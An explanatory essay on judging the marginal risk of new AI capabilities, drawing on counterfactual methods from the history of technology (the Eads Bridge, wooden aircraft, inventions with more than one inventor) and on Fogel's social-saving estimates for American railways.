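# Judging whether a new AI capability adds real risk beyond existing means

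## What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk of a harm when a capability exists and the risk of the same harm in a specified scenario without it. Developers, governments and researchers use the idea to judge whether a new artificial intelligence (AI) model makes a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological attack more likely or worse than it would be without the model. "Marginal" has its economic sense, as in a factory's marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit.

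Public arguments about AI and weapons often depend on this difference, even when nobody mentions it. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. In one, Google's Gemini gave Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a list of five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry, with an estimate of the economic damage from each. Esvelt wants AI companies to withhold far more biological information from everyone except approved users. Google replied that its biologists had reviewed the chats and found only publicly available information that was not harmful. In India, police in Gujarat accused a physician of trying to extract ricin, a lethal toxin, from castor beans, and an investigator said the man had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered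 Google searches. OpenAI similarly responded that public reports suggested he had sought information already accessible online.

Both sides can be right about the transcripts and the textbooks. They disagree about a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had some fact been different. Here, the question is whether the physician would have got as far, or started at all, without a chatbot. Rereading the transcript can't settle this. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create new risks through fast, tailored knowledge or simply make existing information easier to find, which may not be harmless either.

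### Terms and arithmetic

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, with what means and against what defences. The same chatbot can add considerable risk in one threat model and hardly any in another. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the transcripts for The New York Times, thought that the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often struggle to turn a virus into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all, and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch. Their views are compatible because they concern different attackers.

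The baseline is the world, the set of tools or the date against which an analyst compares the new capability. People often choose one without saying so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* that his company tests whether models can produce bioweapons information that a Google search would not turn up, or that "can't be easily found in textbooks". He describes two baselines: under the stricter one, a model adds something only if a search would turn up nothing, while the word "easily" means that a model that merely saves effort also counts. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies also vary in the baselines they use.

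Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with existing means. It measures performance rather than harm, so a model can provide uplift without adding much risk. For example, a model might double the speed at which a novice plans an experiment but leave the danger almost unchanged if the novice would still fail at the lab work.

Absolute risk is the total risk of a harm, whatever its causes. Many safety rules set a ceiling on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The same review describes a comparative rule from European transport regulation, known by its French initials as GAMAB, which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state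 of the art. Marginal risk is also comparative. It measures the change in risk but doesn't show whether the starting level was tolerable.

The basic formula is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the capability − risk in the baseline world

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If p is the probability of the harm and s its severity, with 1 marking the world that has the capability and 0 the baseline world, then

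marginal risk = p₁s₁ − p₀s₀

Suppose the yearly chance of a particular attack is 2 in 1,000 without a new model and 3 in 1,000 with it, an increase of 1 in 1,000, or 50%. If the attack would kill 1,000 people in either case, expected deaths rise from two to three a year, so the marginal risk is one expected death a year. If the model also doubled the number of people the attack would kill, expected deaths would rise to six a year and the marginal risk would be four. The marginal risk would be negative if the model helped defenders more than attackers.

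The same relative increase in risk can correspond to very different absolute increases. A rise from 2 to 3 in a thousand and a rise from 2 to 3 in a million are both increases of 50%, but the first adds a thousand times as much probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A claim that a model makes an attack "50% more likely" therefore needs a baseline probability before it can serve as an estimate of marginal risk.

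Subtracting the baseline risk works well for harms that already happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each parameter of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. In scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the baseline risk from that system is zero, so marginal and absolute risk are equal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends using marginal risk mainly for harms that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, and not for harms it would create.

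### The framework of 2024

The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through a debate about open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so the developer cannot undo a release. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA model leaked within weeks of a release meant for researchers, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the potential for misuse. That October the US president ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. Critics of open release pointed out that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and that nobody can monitor how they use it. Defenders cited benefits for research, competition and transparency.

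In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) tried to give the two camps a common question: how much risk do open foundation models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search? (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks.) The 25 authors came from universities, companies and civil society groups. They adapted their six-step method from threat modelling in computer security.

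1. Threat identification: name the misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and the likely attackers with their resources. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate treatment.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Existing defences: describe what already holds the harm down, whether technical (spam filters) or legal (laws against distributing images of child abuse), and how well it works.
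4. Evidence of marginal risk: show what the open model adds to that situation. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, and a phishing email that a filter would catch adds little, whoever or whatever wrote it.
5. Ease of defence: ask how defenders could respond, including with AI of their own.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion depends on, such as the pace of improvement in models or the agility of attackers.

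The fifth step is easy to skip, but it changes the answer most. An analyst who stops after the fourth step has measured the new attack only against the old defences, which may have changed by the time the attack is used.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached very different results. One was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. The group knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the search with open models. Given code with a recently discovered flaw, the closed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both spotted the problem, so closing the weights would not have withheld that skill. A closed provider could not easily police it either, since a request to find flaws may well come from a defender. In February 2024 the group judged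 the marginal risk low, on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Two years later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that accounts of attackers misusing AI in cyberattacks had become more frequent and more detailed, which is reason enough not to apply the earlier judgement to newer models.

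The other case was fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent. This harm also predated open image models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older face-swapping techniques to produce more than 100,000 of women. But open models made the images easier to produce. Users could tune a model to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared the tuned version, people with no expertise could use it. Many of the models ran on a phone or a laptop, where no provider could monitor their use, and real incidents had already followed. The group found considerable marginal risk and few good defences, beyond action against the tuned models and against the platforms' circulation of the images.

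### The check of seven studies

The group also checked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse against the six steps, and six of the seven fell short. Julian Hazell's study of spear-phishing, meaning fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient, described the attackers clearly but did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Micah Musser's work on disinformation showed that models cut the cost of writing propaganda, but left out the cost of spreading it through accounts that must survive moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues thought likely to be the larger expense. A study by Elizabeth Seger and others treated malware in very broad terms and identified no clear attackers. The studies of voice-cloning scams and fake intimate images made some case for added risk, but their comparisons of open models with closed models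 and older tools were insufficient or missing.

On biological weapons, the group examined a 2023 paper that Esvelt had co-written. The paper clearly described the threat that people without training might obtain and create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. But it did not explain how such a person might proceed without a language model, or compare the model's help with what the internet already offered. Two early trials had found that language models gave no significant gain in access to information over the internet alone. The dispute over the 2026 transcripts is much the same, because it also concerns what a model adds to existing means.

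Only the study of child sexual abuse material by David Thiel, Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff covered every step. They had a measured baseline, with photorealistic computer-generated images making up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they analysed. They described existing defences, including shared databases of digital fingerprints for known images, and traced most of the generated material to the openly available Stable Diffusion models. They also explained that this material would add harm by forcing investigators to search through a mass of lifelike fakes for real children in need of rescue.

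This finding was about the evidence available at the time. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot demonstrate added risk on its own. It cannot demonstrate safety on its own either. The test was also hard for some of the seven studies to pass, because the group did not require studies to compare open models with anything when selecting them. The evidence has grown since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The practice of comparing models with existing means has spread more slowly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still recommends testing open models against existing tools and proprietary models, and finds that most evaluations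 do not do so systematically.

The framework is also not enough to determine whether a model should be released. It provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and it covers only harms that people have already thought of.

### Marginal does not mean small

In the 2024 paper, "marginal" refers to how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and other technology such as the internet. Some readers took the word in its everyday sense and thought it meant that the risks were slight. One objected that the victims would disagree, and cited a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of an executive. The group answered that it did not mean the risk was low. It had found, for example, that the marginal risk from fake intimate images was considerable.

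That case also shows three ways a new means of harm can matter. It may do something that nothing else could. It may do a familiar thing with less time or money, so that more people do it or the same people do it more often. Or it may remove the need for scarce skills, such as the photo editing that an abuser once had to learn or find someone else to do. The group presented tuning a model to a particular person as an advance on earlier tools, but Photoshop users had victimised particular people for years, and tuning mostly reduced the time, money and skill required. Google replied that the information in the Gemini transcripts was publicly available, but that addresses only whether the model did something new. A user might still have saved weeks of reading or managed without a biologist's help.

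## How historians of technology test what an invention changed

Historians of technology have long argued over what particular inventions changed. Like anyone reading the Gemini transcripts, they can see only the one way events happened. In *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, Eric Schatzberg (2014) explains why they must also consider how events could have gone differently. Saying that event A caused event B implies that B would not have happened without A. Anyone who writes that the printing press caused the Reformation is therefore also making a claim about a sixteenth century without the press, even if they never describe one.

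Evidence can support or weaken a claim about what would have happened. Some historians have held that slavery in the United States would have disappeared even without the Civil War. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman presented strong evidence that slavery would have remained viable in the South unless the law forbade it, which counts against this claim. Schatzberg grants that judgements about what would have happened are far less certain than judgements about what did happen.

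He distinguishes this reasoning from "what if" tales, in which a writer changes one event and then imagines everything that follows. He classes such tales as historical fiction, because a historian has to keep imagination within the limits of the evidence. To test a causal claim, a historian has to work out only enough of the alternative world to tell whether B still happens.

### The bridge that St. Louis turned down

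In 1867 St. Louis had no bridge across the Mississippi, and two companies were competing to build one. James Eads, a self-taught engineer, proposed three arches, each more than 500 feet long. His rival, Lucius Boomer, backed a conventional truss, a framework of straight members joined in triangles. Eads's bridge opened in 1874 and was the first in the United States with structural members made of steel.

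Eads's bridge became a landmark, and most later accounts praise his creativity. But the historian John K. Brown notes in *Not the Eads Bridge* that civil engineers of the day condemned most of its design features and its final cost. To settle who was right, Brown compared the bridge with the rival one that Boomer had proposed. He calls this method a "constrained counterfactual", which Vinsel (2014), in *The Value of Counterfactual Analysis*, defines as the study of concrete alternatives that decision-makers considered but did not choose. Boomer's proposal already had a design, a panel of engineers who endorsed it, allies in several railway companies and a street in St. Louis where the trains would come off the bridge.

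Schatzberg says Brown showed that the rejected bridge was viable and almost certainly more economical, though perhaps less robust. Brown judges Eads more favorably in his later book. Wermiel (2024), reviewing it in *John K. Brown, Spanning the Gilded Age*, reports that Brown suggests the alternatives would have been inferior, citing failures of iron bridges, but accepts that an iron truss would have been faster and cheaper to build. The two verdicts differ largely in which outcomes they include. Boomer's bridge does better on cost and opening date, and Eads's on durability and on the rail network that grew up around it. Historians who claim that Eads's design changed something need to specify which of these outcomes they mean.

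Brown also tried a looser version, which he calls a "contingent counterfactual". In *A Different Counterfactual Perspective on the Eads Bridge* (2014), he supposes that Boomer's bridge was complete by January 1871 and follows the region's railways for three decades. Boomer seems to have planned a toll bridge on which any railway could run its own trains, so Brown expects more lines, more competition, probably a second bridge by the mid-1880s, and eventually congestion like Chicago's. He calls this mostly speculation, and the later steps are weaker than the earlier ones, since no evidence for the second bridge is as direct as the 1867 plans for the toll bridge. There is also some reason to doubt that competition would have lasted, because a rival bridge that opened in St. Louis in 1890 nearly defaulted within three years and passed to the railway association that already dominated the city's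 traffic.

### Wooden aircraft

Schatzberg applied the same reasoning to a technology that almost everyone adopted. By the mid-1930s metal had become standard for high-performance military aircraft, and wood had nearly vanished from new designs. The usual explanation was that designers switched because metal made better aircraft, which implies that designers who stayed with wood would have produced worse ones.

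To test it, Schatzberg looked for people who had stayed with wood. He found a few dissenters who combined it with new synthetic resin glues and discussed their research openly in trade and technical journals. Moulded plywood prototypes were appearing by 1937. When aluminium ran short in Britain and the United States at the start of the Second World War, all the major combatants built aircraft with wooden structures. One of them, the British de Havilland Mosquito, was among the war's most successful combat aircraft.

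Schatzberg concludes that manufacturers could have used wood on a much larger scale until at least the end of the war, especially if governments and firms had paid for more research. He also argues that designers chose metal partly because they associated it with progress. The Mosquito is strong evidence that a first-rate aircraft of the 1940s did not have to be metal, but it is weaker evidence that wood could have been used much more widely, since one excellent design cannot show that wood would have worked as well for every type of aircraft. Schatzberg describes his claim about wider use as an extrapolation.

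An invention should be compared with what else was possible at the time. Metal aircraft of the late 1930s were safer and more cost-effective than the wooden aircraft of the previous decade, but engines and aerodynamics had also improved in the meantime, so a metal aircraft of 1937 should be compared with a plywood aircraft of 1937. American carmakers made a similar comparison with the past in the 1960s, when the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked their safety record. They replied, correctly, that deaths per mile had fallen over several decades, but Nader was comparing their cars with the much safer ones that existing research had made possible.

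### Invention, use and the best alternative

Historians had overlooked the later wooden aircraft partly because they tend to write about whatever was new. In *From innovation to use*, the British historian David Edgerton (1999) argued that most English-language histories of technology are histories of innovation, and that they mistake this for the history of technology. An invention changes little until people use it, and the heaviest use often comes decades later. Edgerton (2008) points out in *The Shock of the Old* that steam power was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both absolutely and relative to other sources of power. Older means also stay in use longer than a timeline of inventions would suggest. Germany assembled 625,000 horses for its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, according to Edgerton's *Creole technologies and global histories*.

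The spread of a technique is not an absolute measure of its importance either, because the alternatives also matter. This is the seventh of the ten theses in Edgerton's *De la innovación al uso* (2002), the Spanish version of the 1999 article. People usually pick the better of two tools even when the difference is slight, so a tool can be everywhere and still have changed very little. Edgerton writes in *The Shock of the Old* that to spread widely, a thing "need only be marginally better than alternatives". His example is the paper clip, which offices use constantly even though they could pin, staple or bind their papers instead. Following economic historians, he measures a technology's significance by the difference between the cost or benefit of using it and that of using the best alternative.

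Anyone who treats heavy use of a technology as proof of its importance assumes, usually without noticing, that there was no alternative. Edgerton recalls a newspaper article claiming that the world would barely work without computers. He replies that the writer had in effect asked what would happen if every existing computer suddenly stopped. A world that had never had electronic computers would have kept using and improving alternatives such as punched-card machines, slide rules, mechanical analogue computers and teams of people with electric calculators. Some tasks would still have been impossible, and Edgerton argues that an assessment should measure those tasks and the ones computers do better.

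An alternative may match a technology in its main function and still differ in ways that matter. Before the contraceptive pill, couples already had condoms, diaphragms and other methods, and Edgerton finds it implausible that the sexual revolution required the pill. But the pill was more effective, didn't have to be used at the time of sex, and could be discussed in public. A comparison of failure rates alone would have left out the last two advantages.

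The answer can also depend on which alternative an invention is compared with. The familiar claim that the atomic bombs saved a million American lives rests on a comparison with an invasion of Japan. Edgerton compares them with the blockade and conventional bombing already under way. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, estimated that the Hiroshima bomb did the same damage as 220 B-29 bombers with conventional loads. It also found that Japan's war production would have halved by 1945 without any bombing. Edgerton infers that the atomic bombs may have made surrender easier, but not more likely. Historians still dispute that, and a comparison of damage leaves out that one aircraft did the work of 220. Still, anyone who claims the bombs saved a million lives has to explain why invasion was the only alternative.

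Edgerton's judgements about weapons also depend on the date. Germany spent the equivalent of about $500 million on the V-2 rocket, and all the V-2s together had less destructive power than a single large air raid on a city. He estimates that the same effort could have produced 24,000 fighter aircraft. After the war, rockets carried hydrogen bombs, which greatly changed the comparison with aircraft. Edgerton accepts that his example shows that it is short-sighted to judge a technology only by its early stages. A review in American Scientist (2007) criticised him on a related point, for saying nothing about patents and little about how incentives and markets bring inventions into use. Studying how a technology is used works best in hindsight, so someone who has to judge a weapon before anyone has used it also needs a view of who will take it up and why.

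### Inventions with more than one inventor

Removing an inventor from history is different from removing the invention. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as Brian Potter recounts in an article excerpted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). If Bell had never lived, people would very probably have had telephones at about the same time, and Gray might be famous for inventing them.

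In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) later argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are also paying attention to the problem.

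If that is right, removing one inventor usually delays a technology rather than preventing it. The inventor's contribution is then whatever the technology did between the date it was invented and the date somebody else would have invented it. That interval may be close to zero for Bell, but it could be long for other inventors. The famous lists can't be used to tell, because they include only inventions with several inventors.

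*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers estimates of how often researchers and inventors duplicate each other's work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology from 1999 to 2017 found that separate teams had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. The rate was far lower among US patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

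Clancy then estimated how long an idea would go unpublished if a researcher dropped it. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. A Cold War example gives some support for such long gaps. Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a colleague from the Soviet Union told him that researchers there had done a lot of work on it.

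These figures count against the claim that all inventions are inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about the telephone. Clancy's averages treat every paper or patent alike, and he finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. That fits Merton's condition about attention. Removing one of several well-funded groups working on the same invention probably delays it by months or a few years, while removing someone who is pursuing an odd idea alone may delay it by decades.

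### Objections and replies

An obvious objection to this method is that counterfactuals are untestable in principle. A historian cannot rerun 1867 with Boomer's bridge the way a chemist can repeat an experiment with one ingredient missing. Schatzberg concedes this, and also that philosophers have struggled to say what makes a counterfactual true. He thinks this matters little to historians, because their subject could never be that rigorous anyway. Edgerton agrees that counterfactual history is unsatisfactory, but he calls it "inescapable" because most assessments of a technology already rest on an unstated counterfactual.

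Their replies show that historians need counterfactuals, but any particular counterfactual is only as reliable as the evidence about the alternative. A prototype that flew or a bid that engineers reviewed gives historians something to check, and so a reason to prefer one counterfactual to another.

Another objection is that changing one fact changes others. In 1888 an average of 1,390 railway cars crossed the Eads Bridge each day, more than Boomer's single track could have carried. In a passage that Vinsel quotes, Brown explains that St. Louis would probably not have generated so much traffic with only Boomer's bridge, because Eads's bridge, tunnel and terminals had helped to create it. It is therefore wrong to treat the 1888 traffic as a fixed demand and conclude that the city would have lost whatever Boomer's bridge could not carry. Vinsel suggests tracing such effects through fire insurance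 maps, newspapers and city directories, which record how people rebuilt the city around the crossing.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster posed a dilemma for counterfactual history in *Logic and Society* (1978), partly in answer to Fogel's study of American railways. To work out what would have happened if some fact had been different, a historian needs a theory of how things were connected at the time. But the better the theory, the more likely it is to also explain why the fact was as it was, which rules out the change. For instance, a theory of invention that could predict what engineers would have built instead of the railway might well predict that they would have built the railway.

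Brown's method avoids much of the problem because it begins with a real choice. Investors and politicians could have backed Boomer in 1867 without any change in the economics or engineering of the period. The effects are also easiest to estimate in the first few years, before many other things have changed. The method helps less with a technology such as electricity, which no single decision could have prevented. In some of these cases, simultaneous invention suggests a narrower question. If several people were close to a telephone in 1876, it is hard to defend a scenario in which the world never had one, but much easier to describe one in which it arrived five years later or one country was slow to adopt it.

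### Rules for a usable counterfactual

- State exactly what the comparison removes. "Without AI" can mean without one model, without one company's models or without any language model, and the answers may be far apart.
- Name alternatives that the people concerned could really have used. Good evidence includes prototypes, rejected bids, price lists and the records of people who managed without the technology.
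- Let people adapt. Without the technology they would have improved the alternatives and changed their plans, and some of the demand it met would never have arisen.
- Compare both worlds at the same date, and give the date. A verdict on rockets from 1945 was no guide to rockets with hydrogen bombs.
- Look at use. A demonstration proves that something is possible, but its effects depend on who takes it up, how often, and what they would otherwise have done.

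## Substitution: what the railway replaced

Robert Fogel's study of American railways is the most famous use of Edgerton's measure, a technology's advantage over the best alternative. When Fogel began the study, around 1960, most historians believed that railways had been indispensable to the country's growth, and the evidence looked overwhelming. Boats carried six times as much freight as railways in the early 1850s, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats and had put many canals out of business.

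In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Fogel (1962) objected that such facts show only that railways offered a similar service at a lower price. He imagined a Chicago merchant who sells wheat at 90 cents a bushel, 9 cents of it profit. If a railway cut the cost of shipping by 2 cents a bushel, the merchant's profit would rise by 22%, and everyone in the same position would switch from boats to rail. Yet the saving on all that wheat would be $3.3 million, in an economy that produced about $12 billion a year.

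### The social saving

Fogel called his measure the social saving. It is the extra cost of doing a technology's work by the best alternative:

social saving = cost with the best alternative − cost with the technology

For freight, the social saving is the number of tons multiplied by the difference in cost per ton between water and rail. Suppose a town ships 1,000 tons of wheat a year. The railway carries it 500 miles at 0.6 cents per ton-mile (one ton moved one mile), or $3.00 a ton. The river winds, so boats travel 800 miles. The rate by boat is only 0.2 cents per ton-mile, or $1.60 a ton, but transfers, spoilage and storage while the river is frozen add $2.00 a ton. Shipping by water therefore costs $3.60 a ton, and the social saving is 60 cents a ton, or $600 a year.

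This overstates what the town would lose, because it assumes that farmers would still ship the same 1,000 tons. At the higher price they might ship 800 tons and sell the rest nearby. They would do that only if it cost them less than paying the extra 60 cents per ton, so their loss would be below $600. Fogel had no good way to estimate such changes for the whole country, so he kept the 1890 shipments unchanged and treated the result as an upper limit.

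### Fogel's sums for 1890

How much the railway added depends heavily on the alternative. Without railways, nobody would have sent grain 900 miles by wagon, because water transport was within reach. All the big Midwestern markets stood on navigable water, and so did 32 of the 43 most important markets in the East and South. Seven more were on waterways that had fallen out of use because of the railways, and the other four were a fairly short wagon haul from water. If wagons had been the only alternative, freight would have cost about 25 cents per ton-mile, compared with less than a cent by rail. Fogel calculated that moving 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat 900 miles by wagon would have cost an extra $2.86 billion. Livestock and road upkeep would have raised that to about $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produced in a year.

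Fogel published the full calculation in his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. He began with long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork, which together accounted for 42% of farm income. He estimated how much each Midwestern market had to sell and how much the East and South needed to buy. No records showed which routes the goods had taken. Lance Davis, an economic historian who reviewed the book, explains that Fogel sampled 30 of the 825 possible routes between pairs of cities. Fogel proposed to find the cheapest pattern of shipments, with and without railways, by linear programming, a mathematical method for minimising a cost under constraints. He never solved the problem, but instead used the routes he assumed the solution would have given.

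Fogel then priced the routes. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) give average rates based on his in a working paper that borrows his title, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. Rail cost 0.63 cents per ton-mile. Water cost about 0.2 cents, but Fogel added nearly 0.3 cents for insurance, slow journeys, winter storage and public spending on waterways. Shippers also paid about 50 cents a ton each time cargo changed from one kind of transport to another. Altogether, long-distance trade would have cost at most $73 million more without railways, or 0.6% of GNP. Davis notes that the figure would have been only 1.3% even if the railways had carried everything free.

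Fogel found a larger loss on the shorter trips from farms to the big markets, because railways had spared farmers long journeys by wagon. He put the extra cost for farms within 40 miles of a navigable waterway at no more than $94 million. He assumed that farming would stop beyond 40 miles, and counted the full yearly rent of that land, about $154 million, as a loss. Together these losses came to 2.1% of GNP. A second method, based on haulage costs in a sample of north-eastern counties, gave 2.8%.

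Without railways, Americans would have built other kinds of transport. Fogel designed about 5,000 miles of extra canals, which would have brought most of the remote farmland, by value, within 40 miles of water. He also allowed for better roads. These changes reduced the estimated loss on shorter trips to between 1.0% and 1.2% of GNP.

| Loss without railways, farm goods, 1890 | Share of GNP |
|---|---|
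| Long-distance trade | 0.6% |
| Shorter trips, with existing waterways and roads | 2.1% |
| Total before adaptation | 2.7% |
| Shorter trips, with new canals and better roads | 1.0–1.2% |
| Total after adaptation | 1.6–1.8% |

Fogel guessed that the figure for all freight, including non-farm goods, would be no more than 5%, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001). As Davis puts the main conclusion, Americans without railways would have reached the average income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March that year.

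### The price of the substitute

The social saving is supposed to measure resources, such as the labour, fuel and boats needed to move a ton of wheat, but Fogel mostly had data on freight rates. McClelland (1968) argued in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History* that Fogel's measure therefore bore "no direct relationship" to the benefit he claimed to measure. The measure would be valid only if rates matched the cost of carrying one more ton, and if that cost stayed the same when millions of tons moved from the railways to the water.

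The first condition is doubtful wherever boats and trains competed for the same freight. If two carriers offer the same service, nobody will pay more for one than for the other, so their prices converge even if one is much cheaper to run. McClelland and Paul David, another economic historian, thought Fogel had overlooked this. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), his reply to his critics, Fogel observed that another of them, Meghnad Desai, had accused him of the opposite mistake, treating rail and water as perfect substitutes. Fogel had in fact listed important differences in 1962, including speed, losses and winter ice. But on routes where these differences hardly mattered, the gap in prices is a poor guide to the gap in costs.

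McClelland gives the example of a canal that charges 20 cents per ton-mile to carry wheat, though carrying it adds only 5 cents to the canal's costs. If a railway opens, competition might force the canal to cut its rate to 6 cents. A historian who looks up canal rates a few years later may then conclude that shippers would have paid 6 cents without the railway, when they would have paid 20. McClelland notes that railway competition did force many canals to cut their prices.

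Fogel answered that high canal charges were mainly a transfer of income. In the example, the shipper loses the extra 14 cents and the canal's owners gain it, while the resources needed to move the wheat are the same. He also had evidence that boat owners could not overcharge. In 1883 New York had 4,749 boats registered on its state canals, with almost as many owners, and a state report blamed the owners' financial troubles on their failure to combine.

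Schmitz and Holmes (2001), in *Competition at Work*, found a different kind of monopoly in water transport. A route can have thousands of competing boats and still pass through one place where a single group controls the loading. At New Orleans, New York and the Great Lakes, unionised dock workers earned two or three times the hourly wages of other freight handlers. Some union rules also required skilled workers for unskilled jobs. Once shippers could send cotton from Louisiana by rail, New Orleans lost much of its power over shippers. Between 1885 and 1905, some of its unions changed their rules to make work 20% faster, and some stopped requiring skilled workers for unskilled jobs.

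Fogel's reply covers the high wages, which are a transfer from shippers to dockers, but not the work rules, because slow loading uses up labour that could have produced something else. The water rates of 1890 probably understate the price of water transport in a world without railways, since they already reflected decades of competition with them. Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz did not calculate a new total. In their working paper, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that more expensive water transport would have made the loss from removing railways 22% larger.

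Fogel had a better answer on McClelland's second condition, that the cost of water transport should stay constant as traffic grew. McClelland pointed to the Civil War, when shippers complained of overcrowding on the Erie Canal and freight rates fluctuated widely. But Albert Fishlow, who had done a similar study of railways for the year 1859, noticed that in McClelland's own figures canal traffic doubled between 1859 and 1863, while rates ended up almost where they had started. Fogel had also checked the canal's capacity and found that it carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and could have carried 10 million. Without railways the load might have reached 13 million tons, too much for that canal but well within the capacity of the larger one New York later built.

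### Market access

Fogel assumed that land more than 40 miles from water would be worthless to farmers without railways. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated the effect on land values from data. They couldn't just compare counties that had railways with counties that didn't, because a new line also affects places it never reaches. It may bring their customers a cheaper supplier, for instance. So they calculated each county's market access, which is high if the county can trade cheaply with many people:

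market access ≈ Σ N / τ^θ

The sum covers every other county. N is that county's population, and τ is the cost of trading with it as a multiple of the goods' original price. If shipping adds 20%, τ is 1.2. The exponent θ sets how quickly trade falls as costs rise. Donaldson and Hornbeck used 3.8, so a 10% increase in τ reduces a county's weight in the sum by about 30%.

They built a digital map of the country's railways, rivers, canals and possible wagon routes, and used it to calculate the cheapest route between every pair of counties in 1870 and in 1890. They then compared the change in market access with the change in the value of farmland in 2,327 counties. When market access rose by 1%, land values rose by about 1.1%. Railway companies may have chosen counties that were about to prosper anyway, which would make this estimate too high. But a county's market access also depends on lines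 built far away, and the estimate was only somewhat lower when they allowed for each county's own track.

Finally, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) deleted the railways from the 1890 map and recalculated market access. They conclude that American farmland would have lost 60% of its value, equivalent to a yearly loss of 3.2% of GNP. Fogel's estimate was 2.7%, assuming no new canals or roads were built.

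The two studies differ more about adaptation. Fogel expected his canals alone to recover 30% of the loss on shorter trips. In the 2013 version of their study, Donaldson and Hornbeck found that the canals would have recovered only 13% of the loss and better roads 20%. The published study also finds that neither would have helped much. Fogel's 40-mile rule overstated the canals' value, because a farm 30 miles from a canal still faced high wagon costs. Ten miles by wagon cost about as much as 400 miles by rail or water, and by 1890 the railway network was so dense that the average wagon trip from a farm to a station was about ten miles.

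In 1969, David questioned Fogel's estimate of how much the canals would have reduced the loss, because it implied that they would have returned more than 50% a year on the cost of building them. Fogel defended his result by showing that it barely depended on the construction cost, since doubling that cost would only have raised the total social saving from 1.8% to 1.9% of GNP. Donaldson and Hornbeck's figures suggest that he had overestimated the canals' benefit rather than underestimated their cost. They put the benefit at $53 million a year, against a yearly capital cost of $34 million, so the canals would still have been worth building.

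### Factories

Farmland values can show only part of what railways did. If all the country's farmland had become worthless, the loss on this measure would still have been 5.35% of GNP. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, therefore studied manufacturing, using census records of factories' sales and their spending on materials, labour and capital in each county. They estimate that without railways, and with the same population, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower. This loss is separate from the extra transport costs that Fogel measured, and adding his 2.7% gives 8.2%, about three times his figure.

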